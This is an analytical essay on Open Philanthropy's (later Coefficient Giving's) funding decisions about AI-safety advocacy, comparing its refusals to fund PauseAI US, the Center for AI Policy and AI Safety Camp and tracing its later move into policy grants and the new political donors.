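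Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that it disagreed with how OpenAI had described the risks at its launch. It especially disagreed with the emphasis on distributing AI broadly, which it thought could help or hurt. But the disclosure shows that few people were involved and that they knew each other well.

The Amodeis left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Moskovitz invested in the company's first funding round. Its president, Daniela Amodei, is Karnofsky's wife, as the interviewer said in an 80,000 Hours podcast transcribed by Podchaser. Karnofsky was then on leave from Open Philanthropy to explore safety standards for AI companies. Open Philanthropy later announced his departure in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, and he joined Anthropic after that. So by the middle of 2024 the funder no longer employed the person with the strongest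 family connection to Anthropic. His former colleagues may have stayed friends with people at the company, and one critic thought such friendships were a bigger conflict of interest than money.

The closest thing to a reply is Muehlhauser's statement that grantees regularly criticised the leading AI companies and backed rules those companies seemed to oppose. When readers doubted how common such criticism was, he posted examples a colleague had collected. One reader then questioned whether a journalist on the list had ever received money from Open Philanthropy.

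These examples count against the idea that Open Philanthropy protected AI companies from all criticism, but they answer Elmore less completely. Habryka thought that the funder had become fairly relaxed about criticism of OpenAI and that grantees could safely mix praise and criticism of Anthropic, but that telling Anthropic it was harmful or "should really stop" was slightly risky. He didn't consider this one of the funder's worst problems, and thought it had been much more protective of the companies in the past. PauseAI tells every leading AI company to stop. Examples of milder criticism can't test Habryka's guess, because they don't show how the funder treated grantees who demanded a halt.

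Akash, who had complained about Open Philanthropy's influence over who spoke to politicians, thought its leaders had steered many people towards testing AI models and designing responsible scaling policies because they were too inclined to trust the AI companies. Somebody who thinks powerful AI is coming anyway, and that Anthropic is the most careful company building it, could sincerely believe that a protest aimed at Anthropic would make the world less safe. Friendships may have contributed to that belief, but an outsider has no good way to tell how much.

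Karnofsky's published opinions don't fit the cruder version of the allegation. He had closer ties to Anthropic than anyone else at Open Philanthropy, yet the global pause he described as his ideal in 2023 would have stopped Anthropic along with its competitors. In practice, though, he promoted responsible scaling policies, which let companies like Anthropic continue until their own tests showed a danger.

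The investment is weaker evidence of motive than it looks. Good Ventures was trying to spend down its fortune, so a larger fortune would mostly have meant larger grants. Tallinn also had money at stake, since he led the funding round in which Moskovitz took part, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund still supported PauseAI US.

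## Three test cases: PauseAI US, the Center for AI Policy and AI Safety Camp

Open Philanthropy did not fund PauseAI US, the Center for AI Policy or AI Safety Camp, and critics have linked each case to a dislike of activism. PauseAI US organises demonstrations, while the Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress and held none. AI Safety Camp trains researchers, though its leaders have taken part in Stop AI's protests. Comparing the three helps to distinguish objections to a tactic from objections to a particular applicant.

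### PauseAI US

PauseAI US, Holly Elmore's group, is legally separate from the Dutch organisation that began the movement. By 2025 it had more than 15 local groups, which ran information sessions and taught people how to contact their elected officials. It had also held over 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers by then. It wants a global treaty banning AI that matches or surpasses humans until people know how to keep it safe and under control.

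In late 2024, Elmore described the beginnings of PauseAI US in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*. She started as a lone organiser, quit her job after receiving donations of about $400 to $10,000, and won a grant from a programme called Lightspeed. She then began setting up a charity and a separate lobbying arm, which she said could take over a year and a half. In the meantime Manifund, a charity that runs a crowdfunding site, let the group use its tax status so that foundations could give to it. About a year later, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore reported a yearly budget of $440,000 and a staff of three, and hoped to raise $1 million for 2026.

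Elmore's explanation of why Open Philanthropy didn't fund her changed over that year. In the 2024 post she said it would not fund her "for political reasons" and listed independence from Open Philanthropy among her group's attractions. In the later post she wrote that in 2023 it had given her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause as a policy or as a subject for advocacy, and had lied to her to serve Anthropic's interests. She doesn't describe the reasons Open Philanthropy gave her or mention a formal application in either post.

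If her account is accurate, the staff were rejecting the demand for a pause rather than her as an applicant. There was hardly an organisation to assess in 2023. But she is the only source for the conversation, and she was summarising reasons she considered dishonest.

Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published an assessment of PauseAI US. One of its employees discussed the group on a forum, stressing that the opinions were personal. The employee liked a protest at which activists gave Meta's staff copies of a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Open Philanthropy grantee, and thought it could start "really productive thinking" inside the company. Raising awareness of catastrophic risk also seemed good to the employee, who nonetheless wasn't sure what to think of the group overall. The employee thought that calling for a pause might appeal to the public but put off the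 experts whom policymakers consult, and that the activists sometimes overstated or simplified their claims.

So at least one staff member approved of at least one protest. The employee's reservations were about the demand and the accuracy of the message, which fits the staff's other writing. The employee also explained that personal enthusiasm for a project wasn't enough for a grant.

PauseAI US found money elsewhere, including from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant, nearly half the yearly budget Elmore had reported. The grant is for spreading the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." That is fairly close to one of the messages Karnofsky wanted people to hear in 2023. A funder who disliked the treaty could perhaps have paid for this part of the work.

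The risk to donors is real, though. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (April 2026) reported on the scrutiny both groups faced after an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had been active on PauseAI's Discord chat server, and no funder can vet everyone who joins a public server. The attack didn't stop the Future of Life Institute from publishing its grant to PauseAI US about a month later, although the institute may have chosen the grant before the attack.

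People also confuse PauseAI with Stop AI. Elmore said she had expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to do illegal things, and complained that they had "basically" stolen its name. A commenter on one of her posts had blamed PauseAI for disrupting a talk, then checked with a friend and found that it was Stop AI. Newspaper readers, who probably follow the subject less closely, could easily make the same mistake.

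Elmore's manner might put off a grantmaker too. In the same post, she told effective altruists that they had "lost the plot" and accused one critic of threatening not to care about AI risk because she had made him uncomfortable. Another commenter pointed out that the critic had worked with a member of her team on a project arguing for grassroots outreach to Congress. Others found her bluntness refreshing and thought it would attract people who had grown tired of the movement. But she wrote the post about two years after the conversation with Open Philanthropy, so it can't explain what staff decided in 2023, and the refusal may well have contributed to her bitterness.

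### The Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy in June 2023 to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. Its model bill would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a system's release if it found the audit unsatisfactory. In under two years the group held 406 meetings with congressional staff. Three congressional offices accepted its suggested changes to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed.

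The group avoided asking for a pause. Green-Lowe, its executive director, wrote that when his team mentioned a ban or pause to congressional staff, it tended to get "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". Proposals for mandatory audits got respectful interest and invitations to return. This supports Levin's worry that radical proposals damage advocates' credibility, although Green-Lowe was also defending his own strategy. PauseAI US got its hundred meetings while asking for something more drastic, but Green-Lowe noted that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with junior staff.

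In 2024, several donors wrote Green-Lowe six-figure cheques after half-hour video calls. In 2025, the Center for AI Policy's funding fell by more than half, and that May he published an emergency appeal. The group needed at least $1.6 million a year, mostly to pay ten people, and had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month. It closed later that year.

Green-Lowe named eight funders and donors that he had approached without success:

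- Open Philanthropy
- Longview Philanthropy
- Macroscopic Ventures
- the Long-Term Future Fund
- Manifund
- MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute
- Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten
- JueYan Zhang, another individual donor

Some donors told Green-Lowe that other opportunities looked more promising, some that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, and some that third parties had advised against funding his group, the Center for AI Policy. He didn't say who gave which answer, so his account doesn't establish that Open Philanthropy had lost faith in lobbying. He said donors eventually told him other groups were more cost-effective, but "couldn't or wouldn't" say what they thought those groups could achieve for less money.

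Open Philanthropy probably had no blanket objection to lobbying, since it funded Americans for Responsible Innovation, another 501(c)(4) that works on AI policy in Washington. That grant was $1.5 million a year, almost the same amount the Center for AI Policy needed, so cost can't have been the obstacle either. The two groups did differ in what they asked for. Green-Lowe described Americans for Responsible Innovation as focusing on moderate bills, such as more money for voluntary standards, while his group openly pushed for binding rules to prevent catastrophe. Staff may have preferred the more moderate demands, or they may have thought Americans for Responsible Innovation was better run.

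The employee who commented on PauseAI also said, when the Center for AI Policy was still new, that it was doing good work and seemed to be "learning and improving quickly", though it had less of a track record than some other groups. If other staff agreed, their opinion of it probably fell later, and its internal troubles are an obvious reason.

In a post-mortem, a former member of the group's policy staff wrote that it had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable roles and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early. One of them, co-founder Thomas Larsen, left in the spring of 2024. Green-Lowe said that Larsen had found political change harder than expected, doubted that the group could achieve enough before superintelligence arrived, and preferred research and writing. At first Green-Lowe argued only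 that donors shouldn't treat Larsen's departure as decisive. Later Green-Lowe agreed with a commenter who thought it was the main reason for the loss of funding, and said funders had relied on it "far too heavily".

The post-mortem says its writer had assumed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy, but decided this was too strong after talking to people who knew them. Few funders seemed entirely against advocacy, but many set a bar so high that very few groups could clear it. They worried that a weak group would use up the limited time policymakers have for AI safety, and that a clumsy one would make the subject partisan or get a bad law passed. He thought the first worry was exaggerated, because one meeting may make a policymaker want more. Representative Bill Foster, for example, had visited the group's exhibition of AI risks and then gone to other AI safety events. He took the risk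 of backfiring more seriously and accepted that it justified a higher bar than for research, but not as high as the one funders had set.

That is a reasonable position, and Muehlhauser's arithmetic supports it. But a group can't try to meet a funding standard that nobody has explained. Green-Lowe said he would probably have accepted a refusal if a funder had told him whom he had offended or why his proposals were unrealistic.

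The writer's best guess was that lobbying groups received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5 percent. He was 90 percent confident that the share was between 1 and 15 percent, a range wide enough that lobbying could have been severely neglected or funded at a fairly ordinary level.

One prospective donor found the group's achievements hard to verify and thought it odd that it would appear on a forum asking for $1.6 million within a month. Green-Lowe replied that the group published a weekly newsletter and sent donors an annual report. Another reader, who said little about the work itself, argued that funders usually know more than the public, so if eight of them had declined, there was probably a good reason. One individual donor disagreed, suspecting that institutions were too timid about political action, and gave $10,000 after thinking about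 it overnight.

The argument from eight refusals would be stronger if the funders had judged independently. Some had relied on what third parties told them, and funders in this field talk to one another, so one unfavourable opinion, right or wrong, could explain several refusals. If funders or their advisers were also waiting to see what Open Philanthropy did, its refusal may have caused some of the others.

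Lobbying also carried some risk for donors, even without protests. A government relations professional, citing Politico, commented under Green-Lowe's appeal that opponents had successfully tied AI safety groups to their funders. The commenter thought this might have made prominent donors nervous, though they didn't know whether it had influenced any decision. But Green-Lowe believed his group had improved the press coverage by building relationships with journalists.

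### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has brought people together for part-time research projects since 2017, and has usually been short of money. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, the organisers said they were running the ninth camp without funds and would not run a tenth unless they got some. Five donors had offered $7,000 through Manifund, but the organisers needed another $21,000 before they could keep any of it. They ran the tenth, which drew 405 applications for 32 projects, according to AI Safety Camp's later appeal for funds. For the eleventh, they expected growing demand for projects on technical safety and on stopping or pausing AI. They could run it for as little as $15,000, or for up to $300,000 if they paid participants.

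In *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising*, a former participant suggested that one reason for the camp's funding shortage was an organiser's public stance, and claimed that supporting the camp would be "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy. The head of Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, who had evaluated the camp, replied that its leaders' involvement in Stop AI protests "was not a factor" in the decision not to fund it. He thought it "quite unlikely" that his team would treat such involvement alone as a significant factor when assessing talent programmes. The writer thanked him and added a note to the essay.

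This is the most direct statement about protest that anyone at Open Philanthropy is known to have made, and it is evidence against the idea that staff shunned everyone connected with activism. Stop AI is the more disruptive of the two protest groups, so accepting its supporters would show quite broad tolerance. But the statement covers programmes that train researchers, which can teach good research regardless of their organisers' activism. A protest group's work can't be separated from its protests in that way.

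The camp is also a weaker test of that tolerance than it seems. The team leader said staff turned the camp down before the publication of the post that the essay linked to as evidence of the organiser's views, so they did not have to weigh it. The words "on its own" also mean that protest could still count alongside other concerns. He spoke for his own team, not for Good Ventures or the colleagues who handled AI policy grants, and he didn't give the real reason for the refusal.

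According to the same essay, public perception sometimes mattered to Open Philanthropy's field-building, and was one of several considerations in its decision to stop paying the salaries of university club organisers. Other donors also worried about perception. One of the camp's organisers said that her colleague's image was the only obstacle to funding they knew of, and that some people had given anonymously to avoid linking their reputations with the camp's.

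Donors had plenty of ordinary reasons to turn the camp down. They couldn't pay for technical research without also supporting advocacy, because the organisers shared their pay and feared that separate budgets would split the camp into factions. The essay reported that several people considered the bar for project leaders too low. It said this might discourage stronger researchers from applying, and that the payments to participants, about $1,000 each, probably weren't worth the money. An organiser replied that she wanted the camp to start worthwhile projects that would otherwise not happen, not to attract prominent researchers, who could find collaborators without it.

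The writer still thought the camp had an excellent record for its cost. He warned that donors might be staying away because other donors were, without anyone knowing why. In 2025, however, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the camp $200,000, of which $110,000 was matching money, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp*.

### Comparing the cases

| | PauseAI US | Center for AI Policy | AI Safety Camp |
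|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Lawful protest and public lobbying | Lobbying without protest | Research training |
| Demand | Global ban until AI is safe | Compulsory audits | None as a programme |
| Doubts about the applicant | New in 2023, with one organiser | Hasty hiring, early departures | Uneven projects, shared budget |
| Risk to donors | High, because anyone can join | Moderate, from hostile press | Some, from its leaders' activism |
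| Explanations that survive | Doubts about the demand, risk to donors, a new applicant, favour towards Anthropic | Quality of the group, high bar for lobbying, dislike of its bolder demands | Quality and structure of the programme |
| Explanations that look weak | Dislike of every protest | Dislike of protest, or of all lobbying | Its leaders' protests as the main reason |

The Center for AI Policy is the most useful comparison for PauseAI US. It held no demonstrations, had experienced lobbyists and made a demand that resembled some of Muehlhauser's own ideas, yet it failed to get a grant. PauseAI US might therefore have been turned down even if it had never held a protest. But the Center for AI Policy had management problems that a former employee acknowledged, and nobody has published a comparable account of PauseAI US in 2023.

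The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported all three groups, so at least one serious funder considered each of them worth funding. Open Philanthropy's decisions reflected its own priorities and standards, or those of its donors, at least as much as the applicants' flaws. Elmore's allegation about Anthropic could still be true in the case of her own group, PauseAI US, but the other two decisions can be explained without it.

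A better test would have been a group of experienced campaigners planning lawful protests for a demand the staff already supported. The employee who commented on PauseAI said it would be exciting to see people with "a strong track record in animal advocacy campaigns" apply similar techniques to AI policy. No such group is known to have applied, so it is impossible to say whether Open Philanthropy would have funded one.

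## The move into funding policy advocacy

Open Philanthropy turned down the Center for AI Policy, but by August 2024 it was supporting another advocacy group that worked on AI policy in Washington. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have announced a decision to fund AI advocacy, so its grants are the best evidence of when its approach changed.

### The first advocacy grants

The advocacy grants of summer 2024 followed a smaller grant a year earlier to support the AI Safety Communications Centre. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — AI Safety Communications Centre* says the centre connects journalists with AI safety experts and helps people in the field with their communications. The table lists the clearest published examples since 2023 but omits the videos and the training for journalists.

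| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Aimed at the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Communications Centre | August 2023 | $288,000 | Communications support | Indirectly, through the press |
| Foundation for American Innovation | July 2024 | $423,500 | Policy research and advocacy | Not as a stated purpose |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | August 2024 | $3 million over two years | General support | If the group chose |
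| Center for Responsible Innovation | August 2024 | $3 million over two years | General support | Partly, since its work includes "issue promotion" |
| Recipient of a grant from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund | 2024 or 2025 | $100,000 | Public understanding of AI safety | Yes |

Only the smallest of these grants was clearly meant to reach the public. The two sister organisations, neither of which is a protest group, received general support. This let them choose their own audience, and they could have spent the money on advertising, lobbying or research.

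The three grants from the summer of 2024 total about $6.4 million. That was a real change for a funder that had once paid for almost no AI advocacy, but its research grants grew much faster. According to Berger's March 2026 letter, funding for technical AI safety alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. In its September 2026 update, Coefficient Giving announced $160 million, about 25 times the total of the three advocacy grants, for Resolution, a new organisation that will work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

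The same update mentions more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into safety work. All four recipients do research or recruit people to do it. The update gives no total for policy advocacy, so funding for it may have grown without showing up in these figures. As of early October 2026, Coefficient Giving did not appear to have announced any grant to a protest group or mass-membership campaign on AI, or any rule for or against such grants.

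### The request for proposals

By October 2024 Open Philanthropy had also opened applications for AI policy funding to the public. Applicants filled out a short form, which took about an hour, and staff invited the most promising to write a full proposal.

The final version of the page, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, lists six subjects: technical tools for governing AI, policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe. It does not list advocacy, public communication or campaigns. Under policy development, Coefficient Giving wanted people to work out proposals "in enough detail that they can be debated and implemented by policymakers", but none of the six subjects covers persuading policymakers to adopt those proposals.

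Coefficient Giving did not exclude advocacy, though. It ruled out only work with little bearing on catastrophic risk and work that better fitted one of its other calls, and it would consider exceptional proposals on any relevant subject. In a footnote to an earlier version, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, staff wrote that 501(c)(4) groups could apply for general support. A group that lobbied or held lawful demonstrations could therefore have applied for money to spend as it liked.

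Even so, a protest group would have struggled to get funding. General support required a solid record, and the bar was higher than for a single project. Staff discouraged proposals for new organisations with several broad aims. Their examples of other projects they might fund included a database of AI incidents and a website to track companies' safety promises. The example closest to public communication was a publication about AI governance. They usually wanted a first grant to be between $200,000 and $2 million a year, and by 2025 the budgets of PauseAI US and the Center for AI Policy both fell within that range. But applicants also had to show "strong strategic judgment" and awareness of how their project could go wrong. A grantmaker who thought a global halt was the wrong demand could easily have failed PauseAI US on strategic judgment.

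*Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, a listing for another of Coefficient Giving's calls, includes communicators among the people it is meant for. The funder had likewise classified its cartoons and journalism training as ways to bring more people into the field. The governance team could therefore leave public communication out of its own call without anyone having decided that it was a bad idea.

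The governance call drew more good applications than staff could handle, so in October 2024 they raised the bar and warned that they would reject some proposals they would previously have investigated. They also didn't plan to give feedback on most of the short forms. An advocacy group rejected after that date could easily have mistaken a staff shortage for hostility to advocacy, or could have been rejected out of real hostility without finding out.

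Coefficient Giving closed the call on 25 January 2026. It planned to spend more on AI governance that year, but wanted staff to put more time into "proactively identifying and addressing gaps". That is a sensible way to fill gaps that no applicant has noticed, but it is less promising for campaigners. An open call lets them try to change a grantmaker's mind, while staff looking for gaps are unlikely to seek out projects they don't think should exist.

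Muehlhauser had described some of the gaps a few weeks earlier in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025). He listed "policy development, advising, and advocacy" in important countries that the field had neglected. He also wanted projects to develop and advocate for better model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their AI systems should behave. This is the plainest known invitation to advocates from anyone at the funder. Both kinds of advocacy seem aimed at officials or companies rather than the public.

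He blamed the gaps mainly on a lack of promising applications for most of the work he wanted. Applicants may have clustered around the same few subjects, which would explain why the funder had complained of too many strong applications a year earlier. If advocates assumed that the largest funder didn't want them, they would have been among those who didn't apply.

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched another open call, *Project Tailwind*, for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, with a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. It compares the institutions AI needs to aviation's accident investigators, medicine's trial regulators and finance's auditors, none of which resembles a protest movement. But Coefficient Giving also invites founders to go beyond its own list of ideas, telling them, "If you have a better idea, pitch it to us." An experienced organiser could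 pitch a plan for lawful demonstrations, and the response would be better evidence of the funder's attitude to protest than any grant so far.

### The letter and the new policy director

In Berger's March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving says it has no "single theory of change for how to make AI go well" and is funding a range of work that seems useful in many possible futures. This approach could include advocacy, though the letter does not state a policy on it. The approach also repeats Karnofsky's old preference for work likely to help whichever policies turn out to be right.

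Berger made the first YIMBY housing grants himself, as programme officer for American policy. He recalls that by the early 2010s many academics already believed that zoning rules made homes more expensive, but hardly any organisers or advocates were pressing policymakers to act. By contrast, he says, the AI field at first lacked both talent and "strategic clarity", so the early money went to training and research centres.

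This explains the difference between the two programmes fairly well, at least for the early years. The housing problem had already been diagnosed and people were needed to act on it, whereas staff didn't yet trust any diagnosis of the AI problem. But this explanation became weaker over time. By 2023 Muehlhauser had twelve policy ideas that he thought would probably help, and by 2026 plenty of experts agreed that governments should do something about AI. If AI now resembles housing in the early 2010s, Berger's own experience supports paying organisers.

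He also warned his staff that working with more donors would tempt them to become more cautious. He said he wanted the organisation to keep making "occasionally weird-seeming bets", but did not say whether these might include funding a protest group.

On 9 July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that Caleb Watney had become its first managing director of public policy. He oversees its work on American AI policy, its government relations, and the Abundance and Growth Fund, which supports economic and scientific progress. Muehlhauser, who had handled American AI policy until then, helped recruit him and renamed his team to stress its international work. Watney is due to take over all the American grants in time.

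Watney came from the Institute for Progress, a think tank he had co-founded, and had previously worked at three others: the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to moderate Democrats, and the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center, which favour free markets. His career is that of someone who persuades officials with detailed proposals and can talk to both parties. In his statement to Coefficient Giving, he said philanthropy should provide "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and bring together thoughtful people to argue over the pros and cons, a plan in which protest has no obvious part.

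His appointment suggests more lobbying and better-prepared legislation, and gives PauseAI US little reason to expect a grant. But his background isn't conclusive. People from think tanks know that good proposals often fail for lack of political pressure, and he will also oversee a fund whose interests overlap with those of the housing movement. He was also hiring "policy entrepreneurs", who take up a proposal and work to get officials to adopt it.

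The larger change may be that the job includes government relations. In 2024 Muehlhauser said his colleagues did almost no policy advocacy themselves and left it to grantees. With a director in charge of government relations, the organisation could start arguing for policies in its own name, although government relations can also mean explaining its grants to suspicious members of Congress.

### Other donors and Public First Action

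Legal limits on foundations mean that some kinds of political work depend on other donors. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that the best gifts to politicians and political action committees did about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. He didn't explain how he reached that figure. A donor who agreed with him would give personally, so the gift would not appear in Good Ventures' records.

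Open Philanthropy could pass applications on to more than 20 other philanthropists who worried about AI. In the footnotes to its request for proposals, it estimated that together they would probably give more than $50 million in 2024. An advocacy group that Good Ventures wouldn't support might still get funding from them, but it couldn't count on it. Each gave far less than Open Philanthropy, most were interested in a narrow range of work, and as a group they did not act on most of the recommendations they received.

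Much more money has gone into elections. Public First Action is a bipartisan 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safety rules and has ties to three super PACs, one that supports Republicans, one that supports Democrats and one that works with both. Its purpose is to oppose the industry-backed super PAC Leading the Future. In the summer of 2026, it announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. By the end of June, Public First Action had spent $20 million and Leading the Future more than $24 million, according to a news article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished.

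There is no public evidence that Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, Moskovitz or Tuna is among the non-profit's donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic, which had given $20 million, was the group's only publicly named donor. The law does not require it to disclose the others.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* looked at the super PACs, which do have to name their donors. Six individuals had given to them directly, including the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000. The non-profit, Public First Action, had also passed them at least $5.5 million. Anthropic had barred it from using the company's gift to influence federal elections, so Transformer worked out that this money must have come from other, anonymous donors.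 Public First Action declined to discuss them. Transformer criticised this secrecy even though its main funder, Coefficient Giving, might be suspected of being one of the donors, but its editor could be independent and still not know whether Coefficient had donated.

Citation Needed's *Public First*, which tracks the network, describes it as funded chiefly by Anthropic. If the group's own total is right, that was out of date by the summer, because other donors had given over $60 million and Anthropic had given nothing beyond its $20 million, less than a quarter of the total. The other donors could include Moskovitz and Tuna, but they could also be AI company employees who had become rich and were worried about their industry.

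The couple's stake in Anthropic does not make them donors to Public First Action, because Anthropic's gift came from the company. Forbes India estimated the stake's value at $500 million in November 2025 and reported that they had moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Any grant from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund to Public First Action should appear in the fund's tax return, perhaps a year or more after the payment. A personal gift to Public First Action might never become public.

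### Reasons for the change

Nobody at the funder appears to have explained directly why it began to support advocacy groups, but several of its leaders have said why they want more policy work. In the Forbes India profile, Tuna compared AI to nuclear power, which she said was "essentially regulated out of existence" in the United States because of early accidents. More thoughtful rules at the start might have prevented the accidents and left the industry more room to develop.

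Karnofsky had feared bad regulation in 2016, but he concluded that people should avoid stirring up demand for rules too early. Tuna shared that fear but concluded that sensible rules should come before an accident makes the public demand harsh ones. Her argument supports paying people to press for legislation now. It supports mass protest less clearly, because large demonstrations were part of the campaign against American nuclear power, and a donor who regrets how that campaign ended may not want to help start another.

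She also argued that managing the risks requires coordination between companies and between countries, while competition pushes them all to hurry. Research alone can't produce that coordination. The need to persuade governments to arrange it is a better argument for advocacy than a general wish to spend more on AI.

The funder's leaders had also become more worried that powerful AI could arrive soon. Berger admitted that people who expected this had predicted the past year better than he had. The September update gave shorter timelines as a reason for making bigger and faster grants, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Shorter timelines also weaken Muehlhauser's earlier argument for research, which depended on having time to use the results. But the update does not mention advocacy, and most of the extra money it describes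 went to researchers.

### Critics who wanted more advocacy

Dickens, the PauseAI US donor who reviewed the studies of protest, is among Open Philanthropy's more persistent critics. In *Where I am donating in 2024* he argued that research on making AI safe would probably not succeed before superintelligence arrived. He put most hope in advocacy for government rules to pause or slow AI development.

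He also thought there was an 80 percent chance that Open Philanthropy had bad judgement on AI policy, and as a rule of thumb he didn't want to fund anything it had funded. As far as he could tell, Open Philanthropy avoided policy groups that openly prioritized extinction risk and groups that worked against AI companies, and he wanted to support groups that did both.

One reader called this rule "bizarre". The reader said that a donor might reasonably ignore a funder he disagreed with, but that counting the funder's approval against a group assumed the donor and funder were working against each other. The reader would have been more sympathetic to an argument that other policy work was more neglected. Dickens replied that he respected Open Philanthropy's staff but thought they were making some critical mistakes. He accepted that the funder had not explicitly banned any strategy and said its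 support was only weak to moderate evidence about a group. The rule had barely affected his decisions, because he had looked at what each group did.

With those concessions his position is reasonable, but the claim behind it is too broad. Open Philanthropy's request for proposals accepted only work relevant to catastrophic risk, and a footnote mentions AI causing human extinction. Muehlhauser also said that grantees often backed rules the leading companies opposed. Dickens was more accurate about what groups say in public. A researcher can accept funding to study extinction without ever discussing it with a senator, and the advocacy group that received the most money was known for moderate bills.

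Dickens later reviewed 34 kinds of work and 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities, and concluded that communication and advocacy that gets policies adopted were still neglected. In the discussion of *Stop donating to AI safety research*, one participant wrote that advocacy about extinction was unpopular with big funders, apart from a few such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They weren't sure whether this would still be true a year later. They also admitted that donors find it hard to tell which lobbyists are doing a good job because so much lobbying happens out of sight.

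The Center for AI Policy's post-mortem supports the complaint with an estimate by Green-Lowe, the center's former director, that the average congressional staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. A staffer with so little time won't read a research report unless someone brings it to the office and explains it. The post-mortem also describes seven other groups that donors might support instead, and mentions Open Philanthropy money for only one, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Five of the seven, including PauseAI US, were looking for funds. The list may omit some grants, but if it is roughly right, Open Philanthropy had chosen one main advocacy group and left most of the others to smaller donors.

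### Critics who feared too much

By 2026 some people had begun to worry about an excess of advocacy money. Employees of AI companies expected to become very rich when their employers went public, and many wanted to spend the money on AI safety. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, interviewed Berger about these prospective donors.

In *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay, Leicht warned that political money does harm if it flows too narrowly and too visibly, because it provokes opponents and makes politicians suspicious. He thought industry spending had already made some candidates avoid talking about AI at all. In his view, Washington had only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, most of which thought alike and had good reason to protect their position. He expected new donors to either overfund those groups or give up.

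Leicht wanted donors to build a wider range of groups that could reach candidates in both parties before the 2028 presidential election, not to stay out of politics. His warning is an argument against both a sudden rush and the funder's earlier caution, because new organisations take years to become competent and a field with more advocacy groups could absorb the new money more safely. Watney could take on the work of building these groups, which would suit his background.

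Others objected to how advocates were spending their money. A reader of Transformer's article complained that Public First Action had backed Trump supporters with no real commitment to AI safety over more moderate Republicans, and had alienated possible allies on the left by getting involved in contested primaries.

Advocacy by very rich donors also raises a question about democracy. On the day Coefficient Giving announced Watney's appointment, Berger discussed it with Rob Reich, a political theorist who has written a book on whether large-scale philanthropy belongs in a democratic society. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* introduces their conversation with the questions of how donors will spend the new wealth and what it means for democracy. The concern applies to private lobbying at least as much as to protest, because members of the public can join a march but not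 a meeting between a foundation's grantee and a senator.

The funder's past advocacy also drew attacks. In February 2026 Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* covered Open Philanthropy's old grants on criminal justice and immigration. They included $11.75 million between 2016 and 2018 for the Alliance for Safety and Justice, which campaigns for alternatives to prison. Another recipient, the National Bail Fund Network, is a coalition of groups that helped bail out people arrested at the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. A spokesperson replied that the grants had supported projects to improve public safety, reduce government spending and keep families together, and that the organisation had stopped making them in 2021.

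The story shows that a controversial grant can embarrass a funder for years, including while it is trying to win over a Republican government. Caution about AI protest also offered limited protection, because opponents who wanted to portray Coefficient Giving as a backer of radicals already had a decade of grants to cite, and a grant to PauseAI US would have added little to their case.
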